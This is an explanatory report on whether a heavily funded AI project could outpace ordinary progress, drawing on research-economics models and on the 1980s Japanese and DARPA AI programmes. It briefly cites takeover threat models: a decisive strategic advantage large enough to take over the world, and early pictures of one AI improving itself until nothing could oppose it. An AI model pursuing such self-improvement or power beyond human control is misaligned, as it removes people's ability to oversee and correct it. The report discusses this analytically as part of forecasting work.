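# Whether an ambitious AI project could outrun the ordinary pace of technological progress

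## What would it mean for an AI project to outrun ordinary progress?

Artificial intelligence (AI) advances through the work of many groups at once: companies, universities, government laboratories, and volunteers who share their code. They read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and buy chips from the same few suppliers. For any one project, the ordinary pace is the speed at which the technology would advance if that project did not exist. Whether a single focused effort could go much faster than that is an old dispute among people who study the future of AI, and it has lately become a question for governments too. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a programme to build advanced AI on the lines of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the first atomic bombs. Berg and Ho (2025),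 of the research institute Epoch AI, start from that proposal in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*

"Faster than the field" can mean several things, and a project may achieve one of them without the others. Telling them apart requires knowing what AI progress consists of.

### What goes into AI progress

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers through training, in which a computer works through a huge number of examples and adjusts the numbers slightly as it goes. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Berg and Ho estimate that GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and that Grok 3, which xAI released in 2025, took around 4 × 10²⁶,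 about nineteen times as much. So far, more training compute has tended to produce more capable models.

Better algorithms get more ability out of the same chips. A laboratory that finds a training method twice as efficient has in effect doubled its hardware, and so has every other laboratory that learns the method. Data consists of training examples: text, images, computer code, and increasingly the worked solutions that AI systems produce.

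Most of what researchers try fails, so they need experiments, which also use compute. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* separates the compute used to search for a design that works, to train a system to that design, and to run the finished system. AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, tends to think the search uses the most. Experiments also have to be run one after another. Before a very large training run, developers make smaller runs to find out what breaks, and Berg and Ho suspect that this kind of work helps explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected to train.

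These inputs spread to other projects at very different rates. A good idea can cross the world in an afternoon, in a paper or with someone who changes jobs, whereas a data centre stays where its owner built it. A lead based on ideas is therefore a different kind of advantage from a lead based on chips.

### The finish line

Most of these projects aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take a well-educated adult as the standard and score AI systems from 0 to 100 per cent on tests that psychologists use for people. Under OpenAI's Charter, AI counts as AGI only if it can act largely on its own and do better than people at most work of economic value, a harder and more commercial test. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*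 (2026) rejects all such definitions on the ground that human thinking is not really general, and recommends measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

Experts also disagree on whether AGI is already here. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that later observers might date AGI to about that moment. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports the model's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions. It scored 99.9 per cent when it could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7 per cent on the standard test, which wipes that reasoning. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, does not count either score as proof of AGI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, found one Google executive who thinks AGI arrived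 with the first large language models. He also found a veteran of the field, Joscha Bach, who thinks today's systems still fall short because a truly intelligent machine would need to read far less.

The disagreement over terms matters in practice because saying that a project brought AGI forward by three years means comparing two dates, and the comparison is meaningless unless both dates refer to the same event. Narrower results, such as a training run of a given size or a given score on a fixed test, are safer milestones.

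### Three ways of being fast

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, distinguishes two kinds of lead in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, an edge large enough to let its holder take over the world.) A clock-time lead is how long the next-best project needs to reach what the leader has now. An idea lead is the number of useful discoveries that the leader has and its rivals lack. The same idea lead amounts to less clock time when the runner-up makes discoveries faster. For example, a lead of 90 ideas lasts three years if the runner-up finds 30 ideas a year, but less than four months if it finds 300.

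A discontinuity is a jump above the earlier trend, measured by how many years ahead of that trend it puts a technology. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new version reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of ten years or more substantial and one of a hundred or more large. By this measure, a century without progress followed by a century's worth of progress at once is not a discontinuity.

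An acceleration is how much earlier a result arrives than it would have without the project. It is the hardest of the three to establish because it depends on a guess about when the result would otherwise have arrived. A lead becomes clear when the runner-up catches up, and a discontinuity is visible in a good historical series.

A hypothetical machine that draws drinking water out of desert air shows how independent these are. The best machine of 2010 yields 100 litres a day, and the best yield rises by 10 litres a day each year, so a machine that yields 300 litres a day is expected in 2030.

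Suppose that in 2025 a company hires away the whole staff of the leading university laboratory, which was on course to reach 300 litres in 2030. The company reaches 300 litres in 2030, and everyone else, having lost the people who knew how, takes until 2034. The company has a clock-time lead of four years, but its machine is exactly on the trend and nobody gets water to drink any sooner than they would have without the hiring.

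Suppose instead that chemists publish the recipe for a new crystal that soaks up water. Two companies read the paper and, in the same week of 2026, each launches a machine that yields 400 litres, up from 250 for the best machine of 2025. That is fifteen years of progress in one year, a discontinuity of fourteen years. But neither company leads the other by more than a few days. If either company had not existed, the other would still have made the jump on time, so neither accelerated progress.

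Or suppose a foundation starts paying for extra research in 2020, when the best machine yields 200 litres, and gives every design away. The yearly gain rises from 10 litres to a little over 14, so 300 litres arrives in 2027, an acceleration of three years. No machine along the way is more than about five months of progress ahead of what the old rate would have predicted from the machine before it. The foundation has no lead, since anyone can use its designs.

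The three pose different strategic dangers. A discontinuity catches people by surprise, an acceleration leaves them less time to prepare than they expected, and a long lead concentrates power in whoever holds it.

### Who might attempt it

A small secretive team has the least money of any serious contender and the most freedom over how to use its time. The clearest current case is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded in June 2024. Its website promises "one goal and one product", as Singh notes in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* When the chip maker Nvidia invested in July 2026, SSI had gone two years without a product or a public demonstration, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). A team like this can pursue an unfashionable idea for years. It can also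 practise hoarding, which means keeping discoveries inside the project instead of publishing, selling or leaking them. But it is short of compute. Sutskever argues that AI has moved from an age of scale to an age of research, in which new ideas matter most, but he still took the Nvidia deal, which should multiply SSI's training capacity by ten. SSI is small only in relative terms, since it has raised seven or eight billion dollars, depending on the source.

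A large company can combine all the inputs needed for AI progress. It uses revenue from one model to fund the next, learns from how customers use its products, and can use its own AI systems in its research. No university has a comparable computer for running experiments. But a company has to sell its products, and competitors can study each release and learn from it what is possible.

A government can do things no company can, such as pressing rival laboratories to merge, classifying their results and assigning its intelligence services to guard them. Berg and Ho point to the Defense Production Act, which lets the American government put its own orders first and requisition electricity. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that by 2027 or 2028 the United States will run some form of national AGI project, with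 a core team of a few hundred researchers at a secure site. Levin and Maas observe in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that a state could instead quietly back private companies and leave the work spread across many places. The American government's current flagship project, the Genesis Mission, is more modest than either and does not aim to reach AGI first. Begun in November 2025, it brings 15 federal agencies together with industry, universities and the national laboratories to apply AI to science.

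The remaining possibility is a coalition of companies or countries that pool their resources. Levin and Maas mention the Large Hadron Collider at CERN and the ITER fusion reactor as peacetime models, large scientific projects whose costs several countries shared. Aschenbrenner expects a coalition of democracies to form around the American project. A coalition can gather more chips, staff and power stations than any one member has, and it can stop its members from repeating one another's experiments. It can also produce a clock-time lead without discovering anything, because if the five strongest developers merge, their closest rival is the developer that used to be sixth. But every new member is another place secrets can leak from and another party to every decision.

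### A baseline that moves

An AI project that set out to outrun ordinary progress would now be competing with heavily funded companies. It may once have been roughly right to picture the wider community as academics working at their own pace. In 2020 Levin and Maas estimated that a crash programme for AGI, meaning a project that spends far more than usual to finish sooner, would cost about $80 billion a year if it matched the scale of the Manhattan Project. They judged this to be effectively beyond private means, and no AI laboratory at the time had even multibillion-dollar annual funding. Five years later Berg and Ho estimated the cost of a programme on the scale of Apollo, the still larger American effort to land people on the Moon, and found that it would roughly match what American companies were already on course to spend on AI chips.

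So what would have been a crash programme in 2020 is now part of the ordinary pace, and a new project has to beat a field that already contains several enormous focused efforts. These efforts are also close in capability. In mid-November 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's newest flagship had matched Anthropic's newest model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The field also includes smaller efforts, and Singh cites a count of 29 new independent research laboratories in two years, including SSI.

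The ordinary pace that OpenAI would have to outrun includes everything Anthropic does, and vice versa. If either company disappeared, the field might lose only a little time, but if all the large developers disappeared at once, it would presumably lose a great deal. So even if the labs together have sped AI up, we can't infer much from that about what one more lab could add.

The baseline can also slow down. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, and that this significantly hurt its competitive position. A rival that kept working through such a pause would gain time without working any faster.

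### The main positions

According to the summary discussed in Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of advanced AI, originally pictured one AI from one project improving itself until nothing could oppose it. Others, who often cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano, expect continuous growth across many projects, with rivals never far behind the leader. Kokotajlo himself thought a lead of between a few months and three years could be decisive even if growth was gradual, though he withdrew a key step of the argument in a later review. AI Impacts finds no convincing reason to expect a large discontinuity around AGI, but calls the question open. Levin and Maas think the answer depends on timing, because a crash programme can work only once researchers know which problems remain. Aschenbrenner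 thinks a lead of months could decide a war and that only a government can be trusted to hold such a lead. Berg and Ho claim more narrowly that pooling America's chips and spending on the scale of Apollo could bring the growth of training compute forward by about two years. Sutskever is betting SSI on the belief that the next advances will come from ideas that larger rivals lack.

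## How much speed can extra money and people buy?

People start crash programmes on the assumption that a project with enough money can finish sooner. The time-cost trade-off is the relation between how soon a project finishes and how much it costs. Economists usually draw it as a convex curve, because saving the first month costs little and each further month saved costs more than the one before. Many early studies attributed this shape to crowding, which means that each person adds less as a manager puts more people on one task. Other causes are possible, and crowding may not be the main one in research.

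### Trying everything at once

Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, showed that uncertainty produces the same curve even if people don't get in each other's way. He considered problems with many candidate solutions, each unlikely to work. Thomas Edison is said to have tested 1,600 materials before he found a filament for his lamp. A laboratory with a list like that can test one candidate at a time and stop at the first success. It can also test them all at once and finish sooner, but then it pays for every failure and for any successes beyond the one it needs.

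Testing several designs at once saves time but costs more on average than testing them in turn. Suppose a laboratory has three designs for a new battery and needs only one that works. Each takes a year and $10 million to test and has an independent, even chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (½)³, or 87.5 per cent, whatever order the laboratory tests them in. Testing all three at once takes a year and costs $30 million. If the laboratory tests them in turn, it always pays for the first test, but pays for the second only if the first fails (half the time) and for the third only if both fail (a quarter of the time). The expected cost is then 10 + 5 + 2.5 = $17.5 million, and the expected time is 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75 years. Testing one design and then the other two, or two and then the third, falls between these schedules in both expected cost and expected time.

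| Schedule | Longest possible time | Expected time | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three at once | 1 year | 1 year | $30 million |
| Two, then one if both fail | 2 years | 1.25 years | $22.5 million |
| One, then two if it fails | 2 years | 1.5 years | $20 million |
| One at a time | 3 years | 1.75 years | $17.5 million |

Each step up the table saves three months on average. The first two steps cost $2.5 million each, and the last costs $7.5 million. The last step requires the laboratory to start the third design before it knows whether either of the other two works. Three times out of four, at least one of them will work, making the third unnecessary.

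Scherer proved the general case for N approaches spread evenly over T periods, each approach costing M. If r is the chance that everything tried in one period fails, then

expected cost = (NM/T) × (1 + r + r² + … + rᵀ⁻¹).

The project pays for its first batch of candidates whatever happens, for its second only if the first fails, and so on. Spreading the work over more periods makes the batches smaller and wastes less, but each extra period saves less than the last. Scherer calculated that trying everything in one period costs about 4.3 times as much as spreading the work over 25 periods if the target is a 99 per cent chance of success, but only 1.4 times as much if the target is 50 per cent. The difference is larger at 99 per cent because high confidence requires a long list of candidates, most of which become redundant if an early one succeeds.

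Rushing a project raises its cost further because early results often show researchers what to try next, and a laboratory that starts everything on the first day cannot use them. But teams working at the same time may share ideas or work harder because they have rivals, and a project with several successes can pick the best. Scherer thought such benefits might make very slow projects more expensive than moderately slow ones, but he doubted that they would reverse the overall trade-off between speed and cost. He also noticed that when one organisation runs several approaches at once, they all tend to follow the line its leaders favour. His example was the US Air Force's early emphasis on heat sinks to protect missiles re-entering the atmosphere. A central AI project could have the same problem, with ten teams all working on versions of the director's favourite idea, whereas ten independent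 companies would try a wider range.

Haste can still be rational. In Scherer's model, a project should keep shortening its schedule until saving one more period costs as much as having the result one period earlier is worth. The bigger the prize, the more approaches it should run at once, which is how a wartime government could justify paying for uranium and plutonium routes to the bomb in parallel. Someone who believes, as Aschenbrenner does, that a lead of months in AI could decide a war should accept a great deal of waste. But money cannot shorten a schedule below a certain minimum. The battery laboratory needs at least a year, however rich it is, because one test takes that long. The model also assumes that a laboratory already has a list of candidates, so it does not cover one that has no idea what to test.

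### What haste has cost in practice

The usual measure of the trade-off between cost and speed is an elasticity, the percentage by which cost rises when a project cuts its duration by one per cent. With an elasticity of 2, for example, finishing five per cent sooner costs about ten per cent more. Elasticities are hard to estimate because nobody runs the same research project twice at different speeds.

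Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971), in *The Anatomy of the Product-Innovation Process*, complained that there was little or no information on most such questions, and set out to supply some for 29 product innovations. A companion chapter, *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, analyses what determines the time-cost elasticity and how far firms ran the stages of a project in parallel. Overlapping stages can also save time. A firm that starts building the factory before it has settled the design saves months if the design holds, but pays to rebuild if it doesn't. Mansfield and colleagues also calculated the most profitable duration for each project and compared it with the actual duration. The accuracy of that comparison depends on managers' guesses about schedules they never tried.

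In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (1977), the economist David Teece studied a more routine kind of project, in which firms set up factories abroad using American technology. He estimated a curve for each of twenty projects and found, as expected, that cost fell as the schedule lengthened. Shortening the schedule raised costs by a larger percentage when nobody had yet sold products made with the technology, when the project was large, and when a larger firm ran it. An attempt to build AGI would certainly have the first two features and probably the third, so this evidence suggests that its developers should expect to pay heavily to speed it up. The evidence is thin, though, because the sample is small and moving a known manufacturing process to another country is very different from frontier research.

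*Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018), a much larger study, points the other way. It examined 459 oil and gas investments around the world between 1997 and 2010. On average, finishing a project one month sooner would have cut its cost by $6.3 million. Going faster was cheaper in about 88 per cent of the projects, and only 12 per cent faced the textbook trade-off, in which going faster costs more.

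Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida attribute the result to inefficiencies and frictions that waste time, not to the absence of a trade-off. The convex curve describes a project that wastes nothing, and most real projects apparently fall well short of that. Until they reach the curve, they can save both time and money, for example by deciding faster or not leaving expensive equipment idle. Experienced managers, spending on research and development, large firm size, economic development and political stability were all associated with more efficient use of time. This may explain why Teece found higher elasticities in larger firms, since a firm that wastes little time has to pay for any more speed. Building an oil platform also involves much less uncertainty about what will work than a research programme does, so the source of waste Scherer identified hardly arises.

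How much an AI project could outrun the ordinary pace depends partly on how much faster ordinary work could go. The large AI companies have presumably found most of the easy ways to speed up already, although oil companies had strong reasons to find theirs too.

### Duplication

So far the question has been how to schedule a fixed amount of work. Research has a further difficulty, which is that adding people does not add discoveries in proportion. Two teams may run the same experiment without knowing it, and even teams that know of each other will chase the same promising lead. Growth economists describe this with a research production function, a formula that relates the speed of progress to the effort that goes in. In a simple version,

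speed of progress = α × Sᵏ, with k = λ,

where S is the number of researchers, α measures how productive they are, and the exponent λ (lambda) lies between zero and one. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers, and at λ = 0 newcomers add nothing at all. The economist Charles Jones used an exponent of this kind in an influential growth model of 1995.

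How much work people duplicate depends on how much they share, as well as on how many of them there are. A coalition that pools its results speeds up without hiring anyone. Secrecy slows outsiders, who must rediscover what the secretive project already knows, and it can also hurt the project itself if isolation keeps it from hearing what others have tried.

### Harder ideas

Even a field with no duplication could need more and more researchers to keep up its pace, because the easy discoveries come first. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tests this on Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The paper treats the yearly percentage growth in transistors as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. It calculates the number of researchers by dividing total research spending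 by the wage of a highly skilled worker. Growth was steady at around 35 per cent a year, so a constant number of researchers would have been enough if productivity had held up. Instead, the number needed rose more than 18-fold over about four decades from the early 1970s, doubling roughly every ten years.

The size of the increase in research effort depends heavily on how effort is measured. In a January 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues had put the increase at more than 75 times. The writer of the blog Nintil noticed that one company, Intel, dominated the spending in their data, which raised the possibility that Intel had simply become bad at research. He recalculated using only TSMC, which makes chips that other companies design, and the suppliers of chip-making equipment. Effort still rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015, whether he adjusted for wages or for inflation.

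Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object to how Bloom and colleagues define an idea, as something that raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen more than 64,000-fold on the same data. The objection is fair against the claim that ideas in general are running out, but it matters much less for working out what it takes to stay on an exponential trend. That requires only the number of researchers it took, which rose a lot.

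Duplicated work is easy to confuse with ideas getting harder to find, because in both cases the same progress takes more researchers. If useful effort grows with the square root of the number of researchers (λ = 0.5), an 18-fold increase in researchers yields only about a fourfold increase in useful effort, and duplication explains much of the apparent rise in difficulty. According to Nintil, Bloom and colleagues considered a correction for duplication, and it weakened their result but didn't eliminate it.

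Harder ideas and duplicated work also affect a crash programme on different timescales. The research effort needed to double chip density rose 18-fold over four decades, or roughly 14 per cent with each doubling. If the industry had suddenly hired ten times as many researchers, then stopped hiring, and none of them had duplicated anyone's work, doublings would at first have come ten times as fast. They would then have gradually slowed, returning to one every two years after about 17 doublings. So on these numbers, harder ideas would do little to slow a project whose goal is only a few doublings away, but duplication would slow it from the first day.

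### Late hires

Frederick Brooks, who had run the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the system, and teaching them takes time from the people already doing the work. The number of pairs who may need to talk to each other also grows faster than the team, from 45 among ten people to 4,950 among a hundred.

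Brooks himself called the rule an oversimplification, and a simple calculation shows when it holds. Suppose ten programmers have two months of work left, or twenty person-months, and their manager adds five more programmers. For two months the newcomers produce nothing, and each takes up half the time of one experienced colleague. The team does fifteen person-months of work in that time instead of twenty. The enlarged team then needs another ten days to do the rest, so adding people has delayed the project. If three months of work had been left, the same five people would not have changed the finish date, and if six months had been left, they would have brought it forward by a month.

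Brooks's law applies mainly to the last stretch of a project and to work in which everyone depends on everyone else. Adding people can still speed up a research programme of five or ten years, which has time to train them and benefit from their work. The law matters more for a government that merges several AI laboratories in the hope of a result within the year, since the staff would spend much of that year learning one another's code. It hardly applies to hardware. A researcher who gets ten times as many chips can run more experiments the next morning without briefing anyone, which is one reason money may buy more speed in AI than it did in the software of Brooks's day. How many people can work at once also depends on how far the problem can be split into parts.

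### Steps that have to wait

Some work cannot begin until other work has finished. A company cannot train a model in a data centre that it has not built, or choose its next large experiment before the last one has produced results. If a share s of the schedule consists of such steps and the project does everything else k times as fast, then

speed of the whole project = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/k).

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about machines that split a calculation among many processors, and the same arithmetic applies to work split among people.

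If a project that would take ten years at the ordinary pace gets ten times as many researchers, and λ is 0.5, the work that can be hurried goes √10, or about 3.2, times as fast. If 30 per cent of the schedule cannot be hurried, those three years stay as they are and the other seven shrink to 2.2. The project then takes 5.2 years, so it goes only about 1.9 times as fast. The table repeats the calculation for a field with more duplication and one with less.

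| λ | Speed of the work that can be hurried | Speed of the whole project | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8 times | 1.4 times | 6.9 years |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 1.9 times | 5.2 years |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 2.4 times | 4.2 years |

These values of λ and the 30 per cent figure are illustrative. In these examples, ten times as many researchers would save three to six years of a ten-year project, which is a large acceleration but far less than tenfold. Even with unlimited staff, the project would take three years.

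The curve is convex here too. Suppose the original plan was 100 researchers for ten years, or 1,000 researcher-years. At λ = 0.5, the tenfold project employs 1,000 people for 5.2 years, so it uses 4,200 extra researcher-years to save 4.8 years. Another tenfold increase, to 10,000 people, cuts the time to 3.7 years, which saves another year and a half but takes nearly 32,000 more researcher-years.

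The calculation assumes that no other project is working on the problem. In a field of ten equal laboratories that share their results, one laboratory that multiplies its staff by ten raises the field's total staff only from ten units to nineteen. At λ = 0.5, the field then finishes in about 8.1 years, less than two years sooner than it otherwise would. The growing laboratory's staff may feel that they are moving much faster, and the laboratory may well build up a lead if it stops sharing, but most of its discoveries are ones the other nine would have made a little later.

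A project can also spend money to shorten its waits. If the project with 1,000 researchers could cut its three years of waiting to one, perhaps by paying for power stations and data centres before it knew it would need them, it would finish in 3.2 years. It would need more than 100,000 researchers to finish that quickly through hiring alone.

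## When is a problem ready for a crash programme?

These calculations all assume that a manager can tell the extra researchers what to work on. Levin and Maas use the term surface area for how far people can split a problem into parts and work on many of them at once. A problem with a large surface area has well-defined sub-problems that can go to different teams, but when the surface area is small, progress depends on a few people having the right ideas in the right order, and hiring a thousand more researchers does little good. Surface area tends to grow as a field matures. Levin and Maas argue that a crash programme can succeed only on what they call the runway, the stage at which the remaining problems are clear enough for money and engineering to solve them within several years.

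Levin and Maas give the example of a bomb project that starts too early. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP. Levin and Maas think that if the US government had spent that share on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, or ten or a hundred times as much, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935. Physicists did not discover fission until 1938, so nobody in 1932 could have set one team to enrich uranium and another to design the explosives. In terms of Amdahl's formula, nearly the whole schedule consisted of steps that could not start until earlier ones were finished.

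Funding research before a problem is ready for a crash programme may well bring a discovery forward. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium atoms in 1934 without realising it, and if the field had had more money, someone might have noticed. But nobody can say how much time early funding will save, which is a problem for a project with a deadline.

### Three possibilities for AGI

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought it most likely that AGI has a runway, a stage at which a huge programme could greatly speed up progress, but that the field had not reached it. Some basic ingredients of human thought might still be undiscovered, in which case such a programme would be like an atomic bomb project started in 1932, years before the discovery of fission.

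They also considered that the field might already be ready for a crash programme without most people noticing. OpenAI had just released GPT-3, a language model trained with an estimated $12 million of compute. If GPT-3 fell short of human ability only because it was too small, a government could have overtaken OpenAI simply by spending more.

There may also be no runway, because a last insight might arrive suddenly from mathematics or neuroscience, cost almost nothing to apply, and work on existing computers. There would then never be a list of sub-problems for a crash programme to fund. Levin and Maas would find this surprising, because the atomic bomb, the Moon landing, the human genome and the Large Hadron Collider all took large-scale engineering. But they drew these precedents from a list of megaprojects, which necessarily leaves out anything that was developed cheaply. Public-key cryptography,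 for instance, came from a few people's mathematical ideas in the 1970s.

Governments may also misjudge the timing. Levin and Maas expect that a state which believes it can sprint to AGI will assume its rivals believe the same, and may start before it is sure. Japan and the United States both began large AI programmes in the early 1980s, partly because each was watching the other, and both turned out to be far too early.

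### The Fifth Generation

In 1982, after three years of study, the Japanese government and private companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to run the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project. According to ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, the planners believed that the core of future computing would be logical inference from stored knowledge, so they chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the machine works out what follows. Given a definition of "grandmother" and the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, the machine can infer that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother. ICOT would build computers in which many processors drew such inferences at once. According to Watkins, in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the hope was for a machine that could find out what its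 user wanted and then do it.

*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, over ten years. The project employed around 100 young engineers and did build the computers. ICOT reported that its system, with about 1,000 processors in total and its own programming language and operating system, ran some problems dozens to hundreds of times faster than a single processor. But by June 1992, according to a New York Times report that Watkins reprints, the project had missed many of its goals and the computer industry had moved in a different direction. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

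Tick (1992), who had worked at ICOT and researched logic programming, wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that most foreign reviewers thought the vision a great success and named the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the main failure. His fellow reviewers' verdict looks generous now, because better hardware would not have removed the main obstacle to intelligent machines. A program that reasons by chaining rules has to choose among them at every step. If ten rules apply each time, a chain of six steps has a million possible paths. A thousand processors working together perfectly would let the program look three steps further. Good shortcuts can shrink the search enormously, but people have to devise them. People also have to write down the knowledge the program needs, and much of what they know about the world has never been written as rules.

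### Strategic Computing

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the American military, began its own programme in 1983. Its founding plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), was based on the belief that expert systems (programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules), computer vision, speech recognition and parallel computers had all advanced far enough to combine into "machine intelligence". DARPA promised three military products: a vehicle that drives itself, an electronic assistant for pilots, and a system to help run battles from an aircraft carrier group. It estimated that the first five years would cost $600 million. By 1993 the programme had cost just over $1 billion, according to Roland and Shiman's history of it, also titled *Strategic Computing* (2002).

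All three products needed expert systems much larger than any that existed. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the history, reports that existing systems had about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 of them a second, while DARPA wanted systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 a second. MYCIN, an earlier expert system, had taken twenty person-years to produce 475 rules, and at that rate 30,000 would take nearly 1,300 person-years. So DARPA paid two companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to develop a generic expert system, a shell that could hold any specialist's knowledge. This was in effect an attempt to enlarge the problem's surface area, since hundreds of teams could have filled such shells at the same time. Neither company managed it, and both went back to building systems for one customer at a time.

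By 1988 an upgraded Connection Machine, a computer with about 64,000 simple processors, could sustain two to ten billion calculations a second on large problems, but nobody knew how to turn that speed into general intelligence. Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought that expert systems owed their successes to clever programming for narrow tasks, not to any general principle. "If you don't have the idea," he said, "you can't create it by a crash program." He compared pursuing AI to rowing to the Moon, which is impossible however many rowers you add. The office's AI and robotics budget fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, and Schwartz moved the emphasis to faster computers.

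Roland and Shiman stress that the programme failed to connect its parts. They count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on it, none of which lasted, and budget cuts made things worse. *ARPA and SCI* replies that the managers hardly mattered, because the necessary methods and computing power did not exist. The programme's mixed results favour the second explanation. Speech recognition went through the same reorganisations and met its target of handling 10,000 words from any speaker. Its researchers had a statistical method that worked, and money helped them improve it. Researchers in vision and generic expert systems had no such method and fell far short.

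Both programmes had lasting benefits. The New York Times credited the Fifth Generation with training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers. DARPA estimated in 1988 that its programme had helped about 100 people earn doctorates in computer science. Research funded by the programme showed that computers with thousands of processors could be practical. It also supported a service that turned researchers' chip designs into working chips within two months for a few hundred dollars. The self-driving vehicle never reached the army, but *ARPA and SCI* links it to the driverless-car contests that DARPA held later, and those contests to today's robotaxis. A program for planning military transport did well enough in the 1991 Gulf War that DARPA's director at the time, who was hardly a neutral judge, claimed it had repaid thirty years of the agency's AI spending.

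Neither programme was on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Strategic Computing spent about $100 million a year. Levin and Maas have in mind $80 billion, which is several hundred times more even after inflation. A budget of that size might have paid for every approach at once, including neural networks, to which Schwartz gave little money. But it could not have produced today's results. At ten billion calculations a second, the training run for GPT-4 would have taken about 67 million years. Even researchers who chose the right method in 1983 would have had to wait decades for fast enough chips.

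### A finish line without an agreed test

Martin and Halina, a historian and a philosopher of science, make a more basic objection in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, written in 2019, before the boom in large language models. The bomb builders faced a hard but clear problem, and after the Trinity test of July 1945 everyone on the project knew they had solved it. AGI has no such test. Scientists who study animal minds still disagree about what counts as general intelligence and how to detect it, and the same disagreement would arise over a machine. Success at a single task such as chess is easy to recognise, but a programme aimed at such a task would not be aimed at AGI. Martin and Halina conclude that a crash programme would be a much riskier investment in AI than it was in nuclear weapons.

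The usual reply is that engineers can do without a finish line if they can measure progress and know how to buy more of it. Levin and Maas call this relation between inputs and results a production function, and count it among the signs of an approaching runway. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published one for language models. Such a model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and its average error falls along a smooth curve as developers add training compute:

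prediction error = a × C⁻ᵇ,

where C is the compute, and a and b are constants that developers estimate from small, cheap runs. They can then forecast how well a large run will do before they pay for it. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute cuts the error by 11 per cent, and halving it takes about a million times as much. Those are steep prices, but at least there is a price list. Nobody could have drawn such a curve for nuclear weapons in 1932.

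This answers half of the objection. A developer who knows how much the next tenfold increase in compute will reduce prediction error still doesn't know how low the error must go before the model counts as AGI, or whether any error is low enough. DARPA also had a quantity it could measure and buy, the number of rules a computer could apply per second, and it got the speed but not the intelligence. Prediction error is a better guide because it measures how well the system performs rather than how fast it runs, and models with lower error have so far tended to be more useful. But the curve shows only that more spending will lower the error, not how much closer that will bring the developer to AGI.

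### The behaviour of funders

Since nobody can measure surface area directly, Levin and Maas suggest watching people who know the field and have money. In 2020 Amazon, Alphabet, Intel, Microsoft and Apple each spent over $10 billion a year on research and development, while AI laboratories spent far less. If a laboratory could have shown that a sprint would achieve AGI, one of these companies would surely have paid for it. There were also no credible rumours of a secret government project. Levin and Maas inferred that the runway had probably not begun.

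By 2026 the same test gives nearly the opposite result. Spending on AI chips is roughly on the scale of the Apollo programme, and even Sutskever's laboratory is adding compute. Levin and Maas wrote that a laboratory that suddenly seeks and attracts vastly more money has probably found productive ways to use it. Governments fit this pattern less well, since even the Genesis Mission is not a sprint to AGI.

 

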